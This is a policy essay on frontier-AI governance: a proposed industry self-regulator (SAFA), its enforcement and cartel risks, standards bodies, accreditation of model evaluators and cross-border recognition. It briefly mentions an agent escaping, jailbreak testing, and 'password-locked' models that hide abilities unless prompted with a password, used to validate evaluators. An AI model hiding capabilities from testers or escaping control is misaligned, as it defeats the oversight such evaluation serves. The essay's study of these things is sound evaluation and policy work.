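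Zuckerberg did so in mid-August. An unnamed White House official told Politico that Zuckerberg had opposed the regulator in a call with Trump. A second unnamed person said that Trump had placed the call and that Zuckerberg asked only that any appointees share the president's light-touch approach. Publicly, Zuckerberg argued in an August essay that delaying a model by even a month would "add significant risk to American leadership" over China.

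Chinese developers were only months behind and would not have to wait for an American review to release a model at home. But a month's review does not necessarily set progress back by a month. Developers can continue research while outsiders test a finished model, and some already use their models internally for weeks before release. The delay would reduce their sales more than it would slow their research.

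David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, promoted an even lighter alternative. He had seen merit in Hassabis's idea in July, but by August he was calling the proposed regulator "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and recommending voluntary ratings like the film industry's. Film ratings are a poor model for dangerous capabilities because they help parents keep their children away from a film, whereas a cyberattack carried out by an AI model can harm people who never use the model.

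According to 李, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. Congress was making little progress before the November elections.

### The plan for SAFA

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies began their discussions before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the joint work on 15 September. Nearly everything else known about the project, including its provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information for a report on 24 September.

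SAFA would partly overlap with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023. The Forum funds research, publishes advice on safety practices and helps its members share information about threats, but it does not discipline them. The companies reportedly want SAFA to have more power to enforce standards and perhaps to take part in testing. A person who had worked with the Forum was sceptical, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new institution to answer public concern without solving the problem.

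The reported plan gives SAFA four main jobs:

- It would set standards for safety and security, and support outside tests of models before release.
- It would tell developers how to report safety and security incidents.
- It would turn the companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices.
- It would set qualifications for the people and organisations that audit models and developers.

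The third job could be the most useful because an auditor can check whether a company followed a specific practice far more easily than whether it kept a vague promise.

The fourth job could give the companies a lot of influence over their own examiners. If SAFA required every auditor to have worked at a frontier developer, for example, it would exclude many academics and former government testers. If it set no limit on financial ties, a consultancy that earns most of its income from the companies could qualify. People with no stake in the result should write these rules even if SAFA writes everything else.

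The working group had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself. CAISI already does so, but some members doubt that it has the resources for increasingly complicated tests and want SAFA to add more. The two bodies could divide the work reasonably well if CAISI kept the classified tests and SAFA paid for the rest. They could also duplicate each other's work, or a developer could cite only the more favorable result. Both bodies should therefore publish which version of a model they tested, and SAFA's members should agree not to withdraw from CAISI's tests.

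Membership is also unsettled. SAFA would choose the benchmarks used to determine which models its standards cover. The people familiar with the plan did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or most developers of open models, though their models could qualify later. 信報's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構* describes the standards as voluntary, and Stan notes that the reports specify no enforcement powers.

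The candidates for senior posts reportedly included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June, about becoming chief executive. Beth Barnes of METR and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI, were possible scientific advisers. The companies had not approached everyone on the list. Barnes and Christiano have the right expertise, but Barnes would help set the qualifications for organisations like her own, and Christiano would have ties to a member and to the government's tester. They should at least stay out of decisions that affect those organisations.

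The companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. By early December, they had apparently not announced a launch, a chief executive or a set of rules. SAFA's prospects had improved in late September, when the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which encourages them to meet regularly and set safety standards. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* predicted that Jay Clayton, who leads the White House task force, would implicitly allow the companies to form a self-regulator. Clayton has experience of supervising FINRA from his time as chair of the SEC.

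### What keeps members in line

The American nuclear industry has a self-regulator that looks more like SAFA than FINRA does. Electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island power station. INPO has no statutory power to fine anyone. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other plants, visit each plant about every two years and rate how well the company runs it. INPO keeps the ratings confidential, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with their peers' plants.

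INPO has influence because others act on its judgement. The industry's mutual insurer requires companies to belong to INPO and considers its ratings when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the backstop for both, since it licenses every plant and can shut any of them down.

INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the company running the plant that its recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's chairman and president soon left. INPO's criticism was much more effective once the company needed the NRC's permission to reopen the plant.

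Nuclear operators also have unusually good reasons to stay in INPO. A company cannot move its reactor to another country, and an accident at one plant could turn the public against the whole industry. In INPO's early years, most operators had local monopolies, so they could share embarrassing lessons without helping a competitor. Frontier developers also fear a backlash against their whole industry to some extent, as the reaction to the attack on Hugging Face suggests. But they compete for the same customers, and a detailed account of how an agent escaped may reveal how its developer trained it.

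| | FINRA | INPO | SAFA, as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | More than 3,000 firms | All operators of American commercial nuclear plants | Three founders; the rest undecided |
| Public regulator behind it | SEC | NRC | None |
| Cost of leaving | The firm loses most of its business | Trouble with the insurer and the NRC | Bad publicity |
| Who can see its findings | FINRA publishes disciplinary decisions | Mostly the industry; the NRC has some access | Undecided |

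Suppose Calder, the invented developer, joins SAFA and expects its next model to earn $100 million a month. An outside tester finds a serious fault, and SAFA's rules require a two-month delay, which would cost Calder $200 million. If expulsion is SAFA's only penalty, Calder will probably resign unless it expects bad publicity to cost more than $200 million.

SAFA could use contracts to make this harder. Each member might deposit money with a trustee and lose it for breaking the rules or leaving during a dispute. A $50 million deposit would be enough to deter Calder from leaving only if leaving also cost it $150 million in other ways, such as lost customers and higher insurance premiums. A rule that federal agencies may buy only from members in good standing could account for part of that $150 million. Without such measures, SAFA could enforce only the rules that its members had little objection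 to following.

SAFA's small size also makes expelling a member financially risky. FINRA can expel a brokerage without endangering its budget, but if three companies each paid a third of SAFA's costs, expelling one would cost SAFA a third of its income. Thomas suggests a levy on companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to everyone using it. This would greatly reduce any single developer's influence, but a compulsory levy needs a law.

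### The charge of a cartel

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. In a blog post quoted in an AFP report in The Straits Times, he wrote that the dispute is over who writes the rules, who can take part and whose interests the rules protect, and that the need for guardrails had never been in question.

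The danger is real, even though Cohere competes with the companies it is criticising. The fixed costs of meeting SAFA's standards would burden small developers most, as would equal membership fees. Standards can also favour one way of doing business. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can easily meet a requirement to monitor every user, but one that lets people download the weights cannot.

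American industry has abused safety standards before. In 1980 a plastics company wanted the National Electrical Code to allow plastic tubing for electrical wires. Makers of steel tubing recruited about 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against the proposal, which narrowly failed. In 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of the steel companies, partly because people with an economic interest in restraining competition had voted on the standard. SAFA's founders could abuse standards more easily, because nobody else could attend their meetings and they would not need to recruit extra voters.

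Open-weight developers have the most to lose from such rules, and they have little reason to trust standards that closed-model companies write. But leaving them out altogether would be a mistake. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so testing before release is especially valuable. Thomas proposes that the government, not the self-regulator, set the rules for open models, test the models at public expense, and keep a register of those that pass. Companies that deployed a registered model would have to declare that they had not weakened its safeguards. This seems fairer than making a small open-source project pay for its rivals' tests, but SAFA could not create such a system by itself.

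Competition law limits what the founders can do together. They can probably agree on a format for incident reports without much risk. Agreeing to delay new models is riskier because it resembles a deal between rivals to restrict what they sell. The coordinated slowdown that Hassabis has in mind would be the hardest to defend. FINRA's members have some protection from competition law because Congress told them to regulate themselves and the SEC supervises how they do it.

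*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes the White House accord as something like a soft waiver of competition law, but the waiver would be unreliable. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, had already opened an investigation into several of the signatories over possible harm to consumers, and Trump had threatened companies that tried to slow AI down. The administration could therefore allow the cooperation it liked and prosecute the rest. A White House promise also cannot stop rivals from suing, and successful private plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. The companies may therefore agree only on harmless matters, which would keep SAFA legal but make it nearly useless.

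### Who speaks for the public

Austin also objects that the public has no say in SAFA. She cites a poll in which 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. Respondents did not choose between SAFA and a government agency, but they would probably expect "independent" to mean independent of the companies.

A public majority on the board would help, provided the founders could not choose all its members. Thomas proposes that new independent governors should need majority support from both the industry governors and the existing independent ones. This would keep out people either side distrusted, but it would also let the companies veto their harshest critics. Somebody else would have to choose the first independent governors, and it is not obvious who would do so without a law.

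Board seats are also of limited use if the body examines only what worries the companies. CFR expects that companies left to themselves would concentrate on whether AI can automate its own development, how well it can help with cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and whether people can control it. These are probably the most important risks from frontier models, but a parent may care more about what a chatbot tells her child. CFR suggests a second class of members, including hospitals, banks and public-interest groups, who could complain to a government overseer if SAFA rejected their advice. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for allied governments and protect some funding for work on privacy and other rights.

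ARI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) rejects industry control more fundamentally. ARI, an American advocacy group, wants the government to set binding standards and employ its own examiners. Accredited private verifiers could help later, once the market was strong enough to resist capture, but the government would always decide whether a developer had met its obligations. This would solve the problem of legitimacy, but it would require Congress to pass a law and agencies to hire examiners whom they have struggled to recruit.

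### Is there a better alternative?

Supporters of self-regulation mainly reply that industry can write rules faster than the government, that it can pay for better staff, and that no adequate federal regulator is likely to appear soon.

SAFA could indeed change a test within weeks, but a federal agency might need a year or more to change a regulation. However, Thomas, who supports a supervised self-regulator, warns that without outside pressure, industry's best strategy is to write one acceptable set of rules and then stop. SAFA would face no outside deadline for writing a rule, whereas Thomas would let the supervisor set one and write its own rule if the response was inadequate.

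Thomas puts the pay of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year, which Congress does not normally allow for civil servants. A body run by the industry could pay such salaries, but so could one that is funded by a compulsory levy on the companies and has a board they did not appoint.

*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* adds that capture threatens every kind of regulation and that technology companies already influence policy through private lobbying. A self-regulator would at least give them a formal process that included the government and outsiders. Zuckerberg's call to Trump makes this argument more persuasive. But the argument supports the supervised body that Thomas wants far better than it supports SAFA, in which neither the government nor outsiders have a guaranteed role.

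The strongest reply is that there is no federal alternative. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can probably dismiss the head of any AI regulator, but he cannot dismiss the board of a private nonprofit. CAISI is small and has no permanent director. Waiting for Congress could mean having no common rules for incident reports or auditors while models become much more capable. It seems better for the companies to start SAFA than to do nothing, as long as lawmakers do not treat it as a reason to stop working on a public regulator.

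The founders could make that outcome less likely by writing into SAFA's charter that independent members hold a majority from the first meeting, that SAFA will publish every case in which a member breaks a rule or resigns, and that it will accept a public supervisor as soon as the law provides one. They could also state that SAFA's early results deserve only provisional confidence, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend for any such body.

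State officials should also watch SAFA, because its rules could acquire legal force without any action by Congress. The Illinois audit law relies on auditing standards that hardly exist yet for frontier AI. If SAFA publishes the first detailed set, auditors may adopt it by default, in which case the audited companies will have written the standards for their own audits. Illinois could prevent this by having its own experts review SAFA's standards before auditors rely on them.

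## Standards bodies, accreditation and recognition abroad

SAFA could write its rules without the procedures that older standards bodies follow. Those procedures are slow, but they determine who can object to a draft, who votes on it and what legal effect the finished standard has. Frontier AI has very few finished standards, which limits what accreditors, certifiers and foreign governments can do with an assurance body's findings.

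### How a test method becomes a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a private federation of national standards bodies. It runs a joint committee on AI, called SC 42, with its electrical counterpart, the IEC. If Britain's AISI wanted an international standard based on its hacking tests, it would start with the British Standards Institution, the country's ISO member. SC 42's national members would vote on whether to begin the project, and a working group of experts would write the text.

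Once the committee reaches consensus, national bodies vote on the draft and then on the final text. Each vote needs approval from at least 75 per cent of those voting (ISO, 2026), so if 30 countries voted, eight could block the text. The process often takes about three years. A committee can publish a "technical specification" on a subject that is still developing after an easier vote. Neither document is binding unless a law or contract refers to it.

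Like ISO and the IEC, their European counterparts CEN and CENELEC are private and have national bodies as members. But the European Commission can start the process by requesting a standard to support a law. *Standard Setting*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the later steps as drafting, a public enquiry, a vote, publication and citation in the EU's Official Journal.

Only the last step has legal effect. Authorities must presume that a company following a cited standard complies with the part of the law that the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this "presumption of conformity" puts the burden of proving otherwise on the authorities.

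The first standard to complete this process for the AI Act was EN 18286, on quality management:

- On 22 May 2023 the Commission requested standards for AI, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. It amended the request in 2025, after the Act had become law.
- The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*.
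- CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July.
- The citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

That took almost 41 months. The Commission made its request two months after GPT-4's release, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by the time the standard had legal effect.

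In October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the average time to make a European standard from six years to four, as The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports. Even four years would be far too long to wait for a test of frontier models. More usefully, the proposal would let companies rely on interim results in some cases, and on specifications from other organisations.

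Staff at America's NIST write a draft, invite public comments, revise it and publish it without a vote. NIST took about 18 months to produce its AI Risk Management Framework, from a request for information in July 2021 to publication in January 2023. The framework is voluntary, but legislators can give it legal weight. For example, a Texas law in force since January 2026 offers some protection to companies that discover their own violations and substantially follow NIST's guidance.

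NIST's process is faster than ISO's but easier for a government to influence. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. A government that wanted to change an ISO standard would have to persuade other countries.

### Who writes European standards

In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the drafting of AI standards and that the public could not find out whom the experts worked for. The European Commission replied that it did not know either. The drafting committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the committee's working documents are confidential.

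The Commission cited a questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is mildly reassuring, but a head count does not show who writes the text, because a large company can pay someone to attend every meeting for three years, while a charity may be able to send someone only occasionally.

Seven Commission officials follow the committee's work as non-voting observers. The Commission also reviews each finished standard before deciding whether to cite it. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found on 25 November that this review was meaningful and that there had been no maladministration, but encouraged the Commission to press for more openness. Publishing the experts' employers would be an easy first step.

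### The present state of standards

Under Article 40 of the AI Act, the presumption of conformity can also cover general-purpose models (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). No cited standard triggers it for them yet. The Commission's request for standards covers only high-risk systems, such as recruitment software. Developers of general-purpose models rely mainly on the voluntary Code of Practice, which does not create the presumption.

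The most relevant work at ISO and the IEC is the 42119 series on testing AI. Part 2, which applies older software-testing standards to AI, was published in November 2025 (ISO, 2025). Part 3, on verification and validation, is in final draft (ISO, 2026). ISO registered a project on red-teaming in April 2025. Part 8, on assessing systems that generate text, is probably the closest to the work of evaluating chatbots. ISO lists it as an approved project with a working-group draft.

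| Document | Subject | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Published in December 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Competence of those who certify organisations to 42001 | Published in July 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Applying software-testing standards to AI | Published in November 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42119-3 | Verification and validation | Final draft |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | Red-teaming | In preparation |
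| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Assessing systems that generate text | Working group draft |
| EN 18286 | Quality management for high-risk AI under EU law | Cited, with effect from 14 October 2026 |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests of language models | First public draft in January 2026 |

None of these sets a limit on how much help a model may give with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. An auditor could use the red-teaming document to check whether a developer planned its tests sensibly, but would still have to decide whether the results were acceptable.

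A European standard for frontier models would also fit awkwardly with the checklist that the Commission uses to review drafts. Under the checklist, tests should be reproducible, the text should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and requirements should concern the product, not the competence or resources of a company. But the result of a jailbreak test depends heavily on the testers' skill and how long they have, so a standard that did not specify both would mean little. The checklist can't be absolute, because EN 18286 is about how companies manage their work. The Commission would have to apply the checklist just as flexibly to a standard for frontier models.

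The lack of a cited standard also has an advantage. If Calder, the invented developer, had passed an official hacking test from 2024, the AI Office might now have to prove that a dangerous model did not comply. It would be better to standardise how evaluators record and report tests before attaching a legal presumption to any particular score.

### The accreditation chain

A customer can trust a report from an unfamiliar laboratory if someone competent has checked the laboratory. Accreditation bodies do these checks, using a separate international standard for each kind of work.

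| Body | Standard it must meet | What it could do for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation body | ISO/IEC 17011 | Check the other four |
| Laboratory | ISO/IEC 17025 | Run a defined test on a model |
| Inspection body | ISO/IEC 17020 | Examine a data centre or a release procedure, using professional judgement |
| Product certifier | ISO/IEC 17065 | Certify that a model meets a published requirement |
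| Management system certifier | ISO/IEC 17021-1, with 42006 for AI | Certify that a developer follows ISO/IEC 42001 |

Accreditation bodies from other countries check the accreditation body in turn, through peer reviews.

Suppose a British laboratory called Linton tests kettles. An international standard specifies how to measure leakage current and the maximum allowed. Assessors from the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) watch Linton's technicians work, check that their instruments are calibrated, and ask about conflicts of interest. Linton also measures a sample that other laboratories have measured, to see whether the results agree. UKAS then accredits Linton for this test, which lets a certifier rely on Linton's report and a shop rely on the certifier.

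Linton now wants to test whether AI models give useful help to someone making a biological weapon. No standard method exists, so Linton writes its own. ISO/IEC 17025 allows this if Linton validates the method, which means producing evidence that the method measures what it is supposed to. To validate a kettle test, Linton could try it on a kettle with a known fault or compare it with an established method. But no model's true usefulness to terrorists is known, and Linton can't run a real attack for comparison.

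Comparing laboratories is possible but can give the wrong answer. Suppose five laboratories test the same model and find that it completes 42, 43, 44, 45 and 61 per cent of a set of laboratory-planning tasks. Organisers of such comparisons often calculate a score

z = (x − X) / σ

where x is the laboratory's result, X is the accepted value and σ is the spread they consider normal. If X is the middle result, 44, and σ is 3, the last laboratory gets a z of about 5.7. A score above 3 normally counts as a failure. With kettles, the odd result would probably come from a faulty meter. With AI, the fifth laboratory may simply be the best at getting the model to show what it can do, and the other four may have underestimated the danger.

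UKAS could refuse to accredit Linton's method, or it could accredit a much narrower one, such as measuring how many of 200 specified questions a model answers correctly under stated settings. Linton could do that competently, and the accreditation would be sound at every step. But an insurer who saw the accreditation mark might think Linton had shown the model to be safe, when Linton had shown only that it could count correct answers.

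One way to repair the chain would be to build reference models with known properties. Since 2024, researchers have trained "password-locked" models, which perform a task well when given a password and badly otherwise. A laboratory that brings out the hidden ability without the password has shown some of the skill it needs. It might still miss an ability hidden another way, but its success is much better evidence of skill than agreement between laboratories.

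Company audits fit the existing accreditation system more easily than dangerous-capability tests do. An inspection body may use professional judgement, so an accreditor could check whether its staff know how to compare a release procedure with the records of what people did. Accreditors could begin with these audits while scientists work on the tests.

In January 2025 the American firm Schellman, accredited by an American body, certified Anthropic's AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001. The standard for such certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, came out six months later. Certification shows that a company has procedures for managing AI, but not that its models are safe. Anthropic's certificate did not prevent the incidents with its agents in 2026.

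The certificate would not satisfy the AI Act's rules on quality management either. The European Commission reviewed ISO/IEC 42001 and decided that its concept of risk and its aim differed too much from the Act's. European standards bodies can adopt ISO texts in full, but the law may require changes first. When CEN adopted an ISO standard for biobanks, which store biological samples, the Commission did not cite it until CEN added an annex linking it to the legal requirements.

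### Getting evaluators' methods into standards

The people who know most about testing frontier models work mainly in assurance bodies and developers, and standards committees need some of that knowledge.

An assurance body can submit a method to a standards body. Singapore did this with Part 8 of the ISO testing series, which covers benchmarking and red-teaming. Indiplomacy (2026) reports that Singapore announced the proposal on 20 April 2026, at the start of a meeting with more than 250 experts from over 35 countries. According to ISO, the vote on starting the project had closed on 10 June 2025, so the standard was already ten months into the process when Singapore announced it, and still at an early stage.

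Submitting a method to a standards body gives it a wide audience, but its inventor loses control of the text. Submission is also unsuitable for secret test questions, which could end up in a model's training data, so an evaluator would have to submit only the procedure. NIST is trying a variation in which it writes a "zero draft" with public input and offers it to a standards body as a starting point.

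Seconding staff to standards committees gives a body influence over the details of a standard but takes scarce people away from other work. At AVERI's cost per person, an expert who spent half her time on one standard for three years would cost about $700,000. The EU-backed programme StandICT.eu has given over €7 million to more than 900 European experts, or roughly €7,800 each. That pays for travel and some time, but it would not be enough for a 14-person institute to replace a specialist it had sent to committee meetings.

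Publishing an interim protocol is much faster than agreeing on a formal standard. AISI did not need anyone's vote to release Inspect, its evaluation software, and other institutes adopted it because it was useful. METR has also published a common format for test tasks. The weakness is that the most popular protocol wins, whatever its faults. Each protocol should therefore have a version number, a list of known faults and an expiry date. Standards committees could later adopt the parts that worked in practice.

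### The proposed Taskforce

Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, proposed a permanent group within the EU's institutions to keep evaluation standards up to date. Its standards would promote four qualities:

- **Internal validity:** the result is true in the test setting, and not an accident of how someone worded the questions.
- **External validity:** the result is a good guide to what happens outside the test. Paskov and colleagues criticise Meta for testing whether Llama 3 refused harmful requests without considering that users could cheaply remove its safeguards.
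- **Reproducibility:** someone with the same data, code and settings gets a consistent result.
- **Portability:** other organisations can run the test on their own equipment without rebuilding it.

These qualities can conflict. A secret test protects external validity, but outsiders can't reproduce it.

The Taskforce would publish new standards about once a year, or sooner after an alert. It would also approve outside evaluators and audit evaluations by developers, outside evaluators and the AI Office. Developers would promise to give it documents and deep access to their models. Paskov and colleagues suggested that it could be hosted by either the Scientific Panel, whose members must be independent of industry, or the Advisory Forum, which includes industry and has a permanent seat for CEN. The panel would be the better host for approving evaluators, since companies in the forum could help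 to choose their own evaluators.

Paskov and colleagues recognised that the Taskforce might fail to hire good people or get stuck in bureaucracy. It could also do harm by discouraging new evaluators with extra paperwork or giving people a false sense of security. The Taskforce would also judge evaluators against standards it had written itself. If an evaluator met the standards and still missed a serious fault, the Taskforce would have a reason to blame the evaluator rather than the standards.

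Its standards would also have lacked the legal effect of a European standard, because only CEN, CENELEC and the telecommunications body ETSI can produce those. Under the AI Act, the Commission can adopt "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity, if it requests a standard and these bodies refuse or fail to deliver an adequate one. The Taskforce's methods could have become law this way, but only after the Commission had requested a standard for general-purpose models.

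The EU had apparently not created the Taskforce by early December 2026, although both possible hosts now exist. The Scientific Panel began work in June, and the Advisory Forum held its second meeting on 16 November, according to Uuk. The AI Office runs a separate "Signatory Taskforce" for the Code of Practice, made up of the developers that signed the Code.

Other organisations have taken on parts of the proposed work. The panel helps to develop evaluation methods, and the AI Office has asked outside experts for advice on them, for example through the European Commission's *Call for participants* for a workshop. In November, *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* (Woollacott, 2026) reported on a programme that could lead to compulsory technical audits before highly capable models are deployed in the EU. Capgemini, a consultancy, also helps companies adopt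 AI, so the Commission should not let it decide what counts as a good evaluation. The most useful part of the proposal was to give a single independent group the job of revising evaluation standards every year, and no such group has that job yet.

### The model from accounting

Gadinis, who prefers outside auditors to a federal AI agency, thinks accounting shows who should write the standards. In 1973 accountants' professional bodies founded a committee in London to write international rules. Gadinis says the committee was "a club" for its first quarter-century. The SEC then refused to recognise the committee's rules unless the committee changed.

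In 2001 the International Accounting Standards Board replaced the International Accounting Standards Committee. The new board's members worked full-time, gave up their ties to firms and received salaries from a separate foundation. In 2009 a monitoring board of public authorities, including the SEC and the European Commission, gained the power to approve the foundation's trustees, who appoint the standard-setters. The monitoring board cannot veto the standards themselves. More than 140 jurisdictions now require them.

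This design is attractive for AI partly because the board would need relatively few people. At AVERI's cost per person, 14 full-time members would cost about $6.5 million a year. Regulators from several countries could stop the industry from filling the board with its allies. No single president could dismiss the members or rewrite a test, which is a considerable advantage over an American agency after *Trump v. Slaughter*.

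But the separation from funders was incomplete, because the foundation still raised money from accounting firms and companies. In a 2001 email that Congress later obtained, an Andersen partner discussed a request that Enron give the foundation $500,000, and whether the donation would give Enron more access to the rule-making. A foundation makes it harder for a donor to threaten an individual standard-setter, but a compulsory levy would offer better protection.

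The board was also vulnerable to pressure from governments. In October 2008 the EU pressed it to let banks reclassify some assets to avoid reporting losses on them. The board changed the rule within days, without its usual public consultation. As a result, Deutsche Bank avoided more than €800 million of write-downs in one quarter. The monitoring board, which did not yet exist, might not have helped, since the European Commission is one of its members. An AI standards board could face similar pressure if, for instance, a government wanted a national champion's model to pass.

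Speed is a bigger problem. The accountants began a project on insurance contracts in 1997, published a full standard in 2017 and brought it into force in 2023. They could take that long because older rules still worked tolerably well and the basic nature of insurance hardly changed. An AI board would need to publish provisional methods within months and withdraw them when they stopped working. It would also have to develop much of the science, whereas accountants could draw on a long tradition of bookkeeping.

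Gadinis presents the model partly as a way to manage without a powerful AI regulator, but public authorities play a decisive part in his own history. The accountants' club reformed because the SEC could keep the club's rules out of the world's largest capital market. SAFA would face no similar pressure to reform unless a large market refused to recognise its standards. The EU could refuse, as could American states that require audits. They should now make recognition conditional on independent appointments and funding, since the accountants took 28 years to reform.

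### Recognition between countries

A developer that sells in 20 countries does not want 20 separate assessments, and there are too few specialists to carry them out. Accreditation bodies for ordinary laboratories have had a mutual recognition arrangement since 2000. If UKAS has accredited Linton's kettle test, a Japanese buyer can accept the report without visiting Linton. The arrangement covers only the tests a laboratory is accredited for, so it does not solve the lack of a method for biological risks.

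Governments can also agree to accept one another's inspections, but this can take a long time. The EU and the United States signed an agreement in 1998 that covered inspections of medicine factories. They did not fully apply this part to human medicines until 2019, after they had examined each other's inspectors and renegotiated the terms. Both already had experienced regulators and similar rules for factories, neither of which exists for frontier AI.

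The international network of AI institutes is at a much earlier stage. It began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led its first joint exercise, which tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, hallucinations and performance in several languages. The participants found that small differences in how an institute sets up a test can change the result. Later exercises covered more languages and also tested AI agents.

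These exercises are valuable mainly because they check the institutes' own testing methods. If two institutes get different scores from the same model, they can compare settings and find out why. Llama's weights were public, so institutes could take part without the developer's permission. Sharing unreleased models is harder, but the British and American institutes did it in late 2024, when they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

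Neither joint testing nor a joint statement like the one 21 countries and the EU issued in September 2026 obliges a country to accept another's conclusions. Recognition would require an agreement on which findings count, how each country can check them, and when it can stop accepting them. The AI Act lets foreign notified bodies certify high-risk systems if their country has such an agreement with the EU, but it has no equivalent provision for general-purpose models.

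Nguyen and colleagues expect the EU, the UK, South Korea and Japan to be reluctant to accept an American, industry-funded body as the judge of international standards. The companies paying for it would compete with European and Asian developers, so a strict finding against a foreign model would look suspicious even if it was correct. The body might also neglect subjects that matter more abroad, such as how well safeguards work in Korean. And if American officials classified the details of a dangerous capability, allies would have to accept a rating without seeing the evidence.

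Public funding would not remove all these doubts. For decades, other countries largely relied on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to certify Boeing's aircraft. After the second 737 MAX crash in March 2019, China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the FAA did, and European officials did their own review before letting it fly again. Foreign regulators had trusted the FAA because of its record and trusted it less when that record worsened, and a new AI body would have no record to rely on.

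Allies might still accept part of its work. About 30 countries recognise one another's security certificates for computer products under the Common Criteria arrangement. Since 2014 they have limited this mostly to basic levels of testing and to products with jointly agreed requirements, and each country decides for itself about deeper tests. AI institutes could do something similar. Britain's institute might accept an American report that a certain version of a model solved 19 of 21 hacking tasks, rerun a few of the tasks to check, and then make its own judgement about the danger.

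Nguyen and colleagues would reserve board seats for allied governments, which would also make foreign recognition more likely. But a Japanese board member, for example, could not tell her government whether a rating was justified without access to classified findings, so the allies would need to decide who gets that access before they agree to rely on the body's work.
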